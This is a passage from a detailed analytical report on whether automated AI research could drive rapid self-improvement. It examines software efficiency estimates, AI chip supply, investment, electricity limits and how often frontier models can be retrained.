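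All these calculations depend on how fast software is improving, and researchers disagree widely about that. In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that existing estimates use limited historical data and dubious statistical assumptions. Relaxing some of these assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold. Ho adds that most of the progress may have come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few scale-dependent changes.

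Historical data are hard to interpret because efficiency and compute rose together. Researchers have to infer how well an old algorithm would have done with a modern amount of compute, or a modern algorithm with an older amount, often without results from any such run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce estimated progress about tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. Ho and colleagues put pre-training progress at threefold a year in 2024. For all software, including post-training, Whitfill and two co-authors estimate 3.5-fold, and Ho's 2026 figure is tenfold. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, these rates and Gundlach's imply very different values of *r*:

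| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10<sup>16</sup> operations throughout | 1.3-fold | 0.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing training runs | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, all software | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho, all software | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they define progress differently. The higher ones include gains from larger training runs, and from reinforcement learning and other post-training, which have probably contributed a great deal since 2024. The relevant rate for an explosion on fixed chips would cover all software and hold training compute constant, and none of these estimates does both.

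### Experiments that could narrow the range

More historical data are unlikely to resolve either dispute, because companies increased their staff, research compute and training runs at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Such trials would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. The cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

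The manager survey could detect a strict bottleneck but little else. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the labour speeds up progress 1.40-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 1.41-fold if it is 0. Even Whitfill and Wu's σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes, gives only a 1.47-fold speedup, and no manager could distinguish between these three results. With 100 times the labour, the same three cases give speedups of about 6-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold. A company can run a trial at that scale with AI agents, though not by hiring people.

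A trial would have to vary agents and chips separately. METR measured how much agents speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun as they spend more money. Cunningham and colleagues report that the gains level off at a few thousand dollars per run. But that money paid for both the agents and their experiments, so the result can't show which of the two limited the gains.

A separate test is needed to show how much the size of experiments matters. A company could let some teams use only small models and others use models near the frontier, ask each team to choose its best improvements, and test all the chosen improvements on models of the same large size. If the small-model teams' choices worked almost as well, near-frontier experiments would matter little. Repeating the test with newer AI systems as the researchers would show whether they can learn from ever smaller models, as an intelligence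 explosion would require.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run, to show how much the gains depend on scale. Companies could provide these by testing each new improvement at three or four sizes and publishing how the gain changes. Finding out whether researchers would adapt to fixed compute is harder. A company would have to give a large group of agents a fixed training budget for months, reward only improvements within that budget, and check whether they progressed as fast as a group whose training runs kept growing.

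## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow, and who pays for it?

A company that automates its research could add to the chips it already has, because the world's supply is growing quickly. The question is how much new computing power could arrive while its AI is improving itself.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because chips take time to install.

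### Slower growth than in 2023

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That average includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds it has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

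The total stock of AI chips can't keep growing faster than annual sales for long. It tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million of those were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the year before. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* already put the total's growth at 2.6-fold a year in November 2026.

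Better chips and larger numbers of chips contribute about equally to the growth in total computing power. The performance of a single chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so 2.5-fold growth requires about 1.6 times as many chips each year. Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so the same growth requires spending on chips to rise about 1.7-fold a year. The split between performance per dollar and spending changes with each chip generation. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over, performance per dollar rose by about 80% and spending by a little over 50%.

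Measuring chips only by operations per second understates how fast the supply of AI labour can grow. Running an agent also depends heavily on how quickly chips move data through their memory and to one another. Using a measure that includes both, Epoch AI found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

The largest developers' computing capacity has also been growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which was 10–15% of the total operating worldwide. If its capacity triples each year, OpenAI would pass 10 million in the second half of 2027. The AI 2027 forecast assumed that its fictional company would have about that many in 2027, an assumption that has held up well.

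AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world total grows only until they hold most of it. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years.

### Wafers, memory and packaging

A factory makes the processors in an AI chip by covering a disc of silicon, called a logic wafer, with circuits and cutting it into pieces called dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, whoever designed them. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory dies, comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the processors and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

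In 2025, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips more than wafers did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but getting more memory and packaging required new capacity.

By May 2026, wafers had become one of the tightest limits on the supply of AI chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The newest chips from Nvidia and Google use TSMC's 3-nanometre manufacturing process. TSMC ran its 3-nanometre lines at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100% from late 2025, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.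 TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand for AI collapses.

So the shortage exists partly because phone and computer makers have already reserved wafers that could be used for AI chips. If AI's use of advanced wafers grew 1.6-fold a year from 12% of supply in 2025, and total supply stayed flat, AI would need about half of the supply in 2028. AI's use could grow for several more years, but phone and computer makers would have to give up wafers they have reserved.

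The shortage has also lasted longer than TSMC expected. In April its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that supply could meet demand in 2027. By October, TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026). The company plans to double its 2-nanometre output in 2027, according to 郑 in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). But Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders. Chip rental prices also suggest a shortage, which matters because a manufacturer benefits from seeming sold out. CNAS reports that an H100, which went on sale in 2022, cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier.

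Memory is almost as scarce. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves much less memory for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

Packaging can expand quickly because it doesn't need a leading-edge factory. It was the main limit on AI chips in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Supply was still tight in 2026, and analysts cut their forecast for Google's chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging.

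The factories depend in turn on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. In July 2026, TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion because it orders tools well in advance. 박 reports that in October TSMC described the supply of chipmaking equipment as still tight. Both statements can be true if TSMC has secured its own machines, but a company that suddenly wanted to double its plans would have to wait behind earlier orders.

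Finished AI chips also need servers and networks. AI agents do much of their work, such as browsing the web or running programs, on ordinary processors (CPUs). 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026) reports that TSMC said in October that demand for these CPUs far exceeded supply. CPUs and networking chips are also made from logic wafers, so a wafer shortage affects the whole data centre. On the latest evidence, advanced wafers are the tightest limit on chip production, followed closely by memory.

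In 2024, Epoch AI studied how far training could grow by 2030 and expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the main limits on chip production. That was right for 2025, but wafer supply has since become just as limiting. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a developer could have about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. To own 100 million in total by then, OpenAI would have to increase its stock 2.3-fold every year from 2025, which is slower than it has grown so far.

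Export controls change how much of this output a developer can buy. Nvidia's older H200 chip uses manufacturing capacity that could otherwise go to its newest chips. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved capacity to its Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had ordered. Chinese developers depend more on Huawei, whose separate supply chain produced about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

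### Why new factories take years

It now takes five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process, build capacity for it and reach high volumes, Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), adding that "there are no shortcuts." Building a factory for a process that already works is faster. CNAS estimates that construction takes two to four years, and sometimes longer.

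Much of that time goes on physical work. Chips need clean rooms, because a single speck of dust can ruin a die, and a finished building must still be fitted with equipment before it can produce chips. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by October 2026 and was installing equipment, but did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. The fastest recent schedule is for another 3-nanometre factory, in Tainan, Taiwan. TSMC announced it in October and plans to start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later, with an established process and experienced staff nearby.

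Chip manufacturers have also been cautious. After the pandemic, makers of cars and electronics placed duplicate orders, and chip companies built factories for demand that never came. Similar cycles had already reduced the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the memory companies therefore invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, while demand for AI was rising quickly, and this is partly why chips are in short supply today.

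Chipmakers are now spending much more. TSMC's budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, and 张 reports an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027. The company has nearly 25 construction projects under way. But its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5–9% a year, and little of what it starts building now will produce chips before 2028. If AI took over most research in 2027, it would have to rely mainly on chips from factories that already exist or are under construction.

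### What AI can speed up in chipmaking

AI could shorten chip design much more than construction. Google has used machine learning to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips. Google says the software does in hours what takes engineers weeks or months, though outside specialists dispute how much better it is than conventional tools. Layout is one of many steps in a project that lasts years, so even instant layout would shorten the project only slightly.

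A finished design still has to be manufactured, and Epoch AI assumes that logic dies are made about 16 weeks before a chip ships. Simulation can catch many mistakes before manufacturing, but a fault that shows up only in finished silicon can delay a chip by months, however quickly AI finds the fix.

Better chip designs could still matter a lot, because existing factories can make them. TSMC's next major manufacturing process, due in 2028, will fit only about 20% more circuitry into the same area than the 2-nanometre process that entered volume production in late 2025. Performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year, so most of the gain must come from sources other than denser circuitry, including chip architecture, memory and packaging. AI could plausibly help with all three.

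Suppose AI found a design that doubled the performance of every chip sold in 2027 without using more wafers or memory. At the current pace, sales would add about 83 million H100-equivalents that year, bringing the world total to 137 million by the end of the year. With the new design, they would add 167 million, bringing the total to 220 million, or 60% more computing power. This gain would arrive over the year as the chips left the factory, whereas a software improvement that doubled the speed of existing chips would double the computing power of the whole stock at once.

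AI chips have become faster partly by calculating with less precise numbers, which have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

### How long can spending keep growing?

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. Epoch AI expects world investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of world output and equivalent to 3% of the US economy. The big cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits.

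Developers mostly rent their chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing or investors cover the difference.

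OpenAI's finances look weaker. The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, in a year when the company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing.

Extending these growth rates for a few years shows how spending limits them. Suppose investment is $1 trillion in 2026, world output is $120 trillion and grows 5% a year, and each dollar buys 45% more computing power every year (the 49% above, without the adjustment for inflation). For the capacity added each year to grow 2.5-fold a year, investment has to grow 2.5 ÷ 1.45, or about 1.7-fold a year. For fourfold growth, which is close to OpenAI's recent pace, investment has to grow about 2.8-fold a year.

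| Year | Investment if new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | Share of world output | Investment if it grows fourfold | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 trillion | 0.8% | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 1.4% | $2.8 trillion | 2.2% |
| 2028 | $3.0 trillion | 2.2% | $7.6 trillion | 5.8% |
| 2029 | $5.1 trillion | 3.7% | $21 trillion | 15% |
| 2030 | $8.8 trillion | 6.1% | $58 trillion | 40% |

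The fourfold path becomes implausible by about 2029 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. The slower path would require an extraordinary but not obviously impossible investment boom. Both paths are somewhat optimistic because they assume that buildings and power equipment get cheaper as quickly as chips do.

If spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level, the world's supply would keep growing, but more slowly. Better chips would still raise the total from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to about 100 million at the end of 2027 and 170 million at the end of 2028. Yearly growth would then fall gradually towards 1.45-fold.

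### Could AI pay for its own chips?

The reply to the GDP argument is that revenue from AI may pay for the investment. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and OpenAI's was nearly three times. Their combined revenue for the quarter was $27 billion, an annual rate of about $108 billion. If that rate tripled every year, it would reach $8.7 trillion in late 2030, enough to pay for the industry's whole investment on the slower path.

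Such revenue would be about 6% of world output. Income from work makes up roughly half of the world's income, so AI would have to earn as much as people are now paid for about an eighth of all work. A system that could do most office jobs might do that much work, but competition between developers would probably push its price far below a human salary. AI could also make the economy larger, so that the same investment would be a smaller share of output. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the ways the economic loop could relieve a shortage of computing power.

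The financing is vulnerable because companies have to order chips and factories years before the revenue arrives, so investors have to fund them on the expectation of that revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144% the quarter before. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November. In October, Asian chip shares fell on doubts about whether AI companies could keep financing the build-out. TSMC replied that it had examined its customers' finances, construction sites and power supply, and still found more demand than it could meet. TSMC has reason to check carefully, because it would be left with unused factories if demand fell short.

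If AI suddenly became far more valuable, a developer could immediately spend more to take over chips from other users. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. A company with 15% of the world's working AI chips could increase its computing power less than sevenfold even if it took over all the rest, and existing contracts and rival bidders would keep the increase far smaller.

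## Can electricity supply keep up?

A developer that takes over another company's chips usually gets the power supply that runs them, but newly made chips need new power. A grid connection can take longer to get than the chips, so electricity could slow AI research even if chip factories kept up with demand. How much it would slow research depends on how much research a given amount of power can support.

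### What one gigawatt can do

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for about a million US homes, according to Epoch AI. Cooling and power equipment use some of the electricity an AI site draws. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times what its computing equipment needs at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. At a ratio of 1.2, a site drawing 1 GW has about 833 MW for its computing equipment.

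For Vera Rubin, its newest system, Nvidia tells builders to plan for up to 227 kilowatts per rack. A rack holds 72 AI chips, so each chip needs about 3.15 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, and the site can power about 264,000 chips. Nvidia rates each one at 17.5 quadrillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's rated speed, and Epoch AI assumes 30% in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025). In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site would perform

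$$264{,}000\times1.75\times10^{16}\times0.3\times8.64\times10^{6}\approx1.2\times10^{28}\ \text{operations}$$

That is about 24 times the computation used in xAI's training run for Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in October 2025. The same power could instead run 240 experiments a day, each using a thousandth of the computation that trained Grok 4.

If the chips use 16-bit numbers, they run less than a quarter as fast, and the total falls to about 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Nvidia claims that 100 MW can support 40,000 of these chips, which would mean 400,000 at this site. It gets the higher number by cooling with warmer water, which takes less energy, and by using software that shifts unused power between racks. But Nvidia says training offers less room for such savings than inference, because training draws more power per chip.

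### What the demand figures count

Amazon runs the largest AI site as of November 2026, in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic. It had about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

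According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. This implies that computing capacity per watt at record sites grew about 43% a year.

One training run may use only part of a site. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimates that the largest runs of 2025 used 100 to 150 MW, up from 22 MW for GPT-4 in early 2023. It forecasts that the largest runs will need 1–2 GW by 2028. Epoch AI forecasts 4–16 GW for 2030.

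The forecast starts from growth in training compute of about 4.2-fold a year. Part of that growth comes from more efficient chips and longer runs, and the rest needs more power. If efficiency rises 40% a year and runs get 15% longer, power has to grow by

$$\frac{4.2}{1.4\times1.15}\approx2.6\ \text{times a year}$$

If runs stop getting longer, the figure is 3. Finishing the same run in half the time takes twice the power, so a company that retrained its largest model more often would reach its power limit sooner.

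Industry-wide estimates usually give energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh) per year. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. This total includes ordinary websites and company databases. Enlit reports that AI-focused data centres account for 465 TWh of it, three times their 2025 use.

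*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) projects that US data centres will use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. That would be two thirds of the IEA's figure for the entire world. Smith and colleagues say their projection differs from an earlier IEA one because of assumptions about how many servers and AI chips will ship. Their figure may be somewhat high, because they assume that all custom AI chips, such as Google's, go to US sites.

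| Estimate | What it covers | Recent level | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing equipment at the largest site | 1.0 GW (2026) | 2.3 GW (2028) |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | Peak power of the largest training run | 0.10–0.15 GW (2025) | 4–16 GW (2030) |
| Epoch AI (2030 projection made with EPRI in August 2025) | Capacity of the world's AI data centres | 30 GW (end of 2025) | over 100 GW (2030) |
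| IEA | Average use by the world's AI-focused data centres | 18 GW (2025) | 53 GW (2030) |
| IEA | Average use by all the world's data centres | 55 GW (2025) | 108 GW (2030) |
| Smith and colleagues | Average use by all US data centres | 22 GW (2024) | 74 GW (2030) |

Data centres use less power on average than their capacity because equipment does not always run at full power. Their grid connections have to be larger than that capacity because operators want a reserve for failures and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of the power they reserve, so US sites would need 148 GW of connections by 2030.

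### Why new power is slow to arrive

Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less. Connecting it to the grid can take much longer. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that US grid connection requests for 200 MW or more took over 55 months to process. At that pace, a developer that applied today would wait until mid-2031. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for a single AI customer, which might go bankrupt or need less electricity than it ordered.

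A developer that wants to generate its own power also has to wait for equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes their supply as a crunch. The agency also expects rising power use per rack to strain manufacturers' ability to expand production of transformers and power electronics fast enough. Some of this equipment depends on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

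Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a survey in which three quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities. Activists have organised more than 130 protests. The Economist counted at least 20 US projects cancelled in the first quarter of 2026. New York's July 2026 order added to the obstacles in that state.

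Many proposed data centres would never have been built, so cancellations reduce the number of proposals more than they reduce the capacity likely to exist in 2030. In the low scenario in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), developers finish most of the sites now under construction but only a quarter of those in advanced planning, and data centres still use 9% of US electricity in 2030, about twice today's share. In the high scenario they use 17%. This range is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026*, so forecasters have recently had to raise their estimates despite the delays.

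### Ways around the grid

Developers can afford expensive electricity because chips cost so much more. By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the racks for a 1 GW site cost about $15 billion and the buildings about $9 billion. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost less than $0.9 billion, so paying double for it would be much cheaper than leaving the chips idle.

Many US developers therefore plan to burn gas on site. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Using satellite tracking, it found that work had begun on about a fifth of the planned US projects. A site without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. On-site gas can fill part of the gap, but because of the turbine shortage it isn't always faster than waiting for a grid connection.

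A more flexible data centre, one that can use less power when demand peaks, might connect to the grid sooner. Power companies build grids for the few hours of highest demand, so much of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. A 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, found that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new data centres if they reduced their use for the equivalent of about 22 hours a year. Even if all those hours fell within one 100-day training run, the run would lose less than 1% of its time. So far the practical evidence comes from trials. EPRI and more than 45 companies have begun testing flexible data centres in North Carolina, Arizona and Paris.

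Batteries make such flexibility easier. An AI site's power draw can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and batteries can absorb these swings or supply the site briefly when the grid is short. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. But batteries have to be charged, so they make better use of existing power plants without removing the need for new ones.

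Some developers are building abroad. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to grow from about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million at the start of 2028, which would make it larger than any AI site operating today. Large sites are also under way in Malaysia and Portugal. The war with Iran makes building in the Gulf risky. The IEA reports attacks on data centres in conflict zones, and its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) links the war to higher generating costs in many regions. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably slow the expansion of AI computing without derailing it.

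China has power lines that can carry more than 10 GW, but its developers have fewer advanced chips. A large Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### One very large run or many smaller jobs

Even Fairwater, at its full planned size, would be too small for a 4 GW training run, the low end of the forecast range for 2030. Crusoe, a data-centre company, is among the developers planning larger sites, and says it designed one in Wyoming to grow to as much as 10 GW. Until a single site can supply 4 GW, a run that large would have to use several sites at once. Epoch AI worked out how a run could use 10 GW spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare.

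Every site would hold a copy of the model and process its own part of each batch of training text. The sites would then exchange their proposed changes to the model, average them and start the next batch. A batch would take about 4.8 seconds, and with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, the exchange would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take only about 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

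Nobody has trained a frontier model over such distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. More sites mean more equipment that can fail and more permits to obtain. The gas plants' owners might also be unwilling to sell that much power. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites as long as they can find enough power for them. Still, the engineering case for using several sites is strong enough that a shortage of 10 GW sites probably won't cap the size of training runs by itself.

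Most AI research doesn't need a huge site. Separate experiments and AI researchers working on separate problems hardly need to exchange data. In reinforcement learning, different sites can generate attempts at tasks and send back the results. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power. If so, at least two thirds of the work could run wherever electricity is available.

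A limit on the largest training run would therefore not affect most of the computing that a software loop uses. It would matter more if new algorithms showed their full value only in larger and larger runs, as many past algorithms did.

### More computation from each joule

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen about 40% a year, compared with 26% for a broader group of chips. Chips account for only about 40% of the power used at an AI site, so more efficient servers, networks and cooling can also help. Nvidia says that cooling at higher temperatures and using its power-sharing software can let a site run up to 40% more chips on the same power supply, though a site can make that change only once.

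Software has helped even more. The IEA reports that better software and hardware together have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres still grew 50% in 2025, as more people used AI and gave it harder work. An agent's task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Economists call it a rebound effect when something becomes cheaper to use and people use more of it. An AI company short of power has good reason to use the energy it saves to run more agents. Efficiency gains would then speed up its research without lowering its electricity use.

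### How much growth power allows

Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grew at that rate and energy efficiency improved 40% a year, AI's power capacity would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 95 GW two years later and 550 GW at the end of 2030. That 2030 figure is far above any of the projections. Running continuously, 550 GW would use about 15% of the world's electricity in 2030, as implied by the IEA's figures.

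EPRI and Epoch AI consider more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030. That projection may now be too low, because they made it when they thought US capacity was only 5 GW. EPRI's high scenario gives a rough upper figure. If data centres used 17% of US electricity, they would use about 740 TWh a year more than in 2024, or an extra 85 GW on average. If all of that increase went to AI and the United States had half the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI assumes, the world total would be about 170 GW on average, or about 200 GW of capacity. The table gives the growth in computing power from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030.

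| AI power capacity in 2030 | Efficiency rises 26% a year | Efficiency rises 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 11-fold (1.6-fold a year) | 18-fold (1.8-fold a year) |
| 200 GW | 21-fold (1.8-fold a year) | 36-fold (2.0-fold a year) |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring a 98-fold increase over the same period, so on these estimates electricity would become a tighter limit than chip production before 2030. The best evidence against this is the IEA's satellite tracking, which shows that the capacity of specialised AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, or doubled about once a year. If all AI capacity kept growing that fast, power would not limit chips. But AI would then need about a third of the world's electricity by the end of 2030, so growth has to slow, probably around 2028 or 2029.

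A power shortage would slow the growth of computing but leave existing computing in place, so it would not by itself rule out a software intelligence explosion. Developers could also keep adding computing power without any new electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, replacing two-year-old chips would nearly double a site's computing power on the same grid connection.

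## How often can a model be retrained, and how much does that slow the loop?

A company's AI researchers can benefit from a change that makes a finished model run faster the same day, but they usually have to wait for a new model to be trained before they benefit from one that makes models more capable. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this loop the *generation time*, which in AI research is the time from one model to a successor that takes over its research work.

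### From minutes to months

Training from scratch takes longest. Chan and colleagues estimate that frontier runs take three months or more, and a company usually has to train from scratch to change a model's size or basic design.

Continued pre-training trains an existing model on more text. In *K2-Horizon*, the mid-training stage used about an eighth as many tokens as pre-training. If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, a company that needs 90 days for pre-training would need about 11 days for a similar mid-training stage.

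Post-training took the same team 13.3 days. Reinforcement learning is hard to speed up when agents practise on long tasks, because the company has to wait for an attempt to finish before scoring it.

Changes to prompts, tools or the code that runs a model need no training and can take effect within minutes. Ord notes that an agent can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. He expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

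Post-training has gone much further. *Pre-training loss* measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), responding to similar figures from OpenAI. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same loss, 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose from 130 to 140.5, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

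OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had almost equal losses. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose 18 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. So post-training alone can sustain rapid progress for about a year. But much of that gain came from teaching models to reason at length before answering, a change a company can make only once.

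Pre-training has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic had unreleased models in August, September and November with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Anthropic therefore got a better pre-trained model every month or two, whether from new runs, continued pre-training or several runs side by side.

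### Release dates in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each updated their top line of models about every eight weeks this year. The release dates up to July come from Epoch AI's index, and IT之家 reported the early September releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the date for GPT-6.2, and Epoch AI's November newsletter gives the date for Fable 5.2.

| OpenAI | Days since last | Anthropic | Days since last |
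|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | – | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | – |
| GPT-5.4, 5 March | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 70 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 77 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 56 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 75 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 69 |

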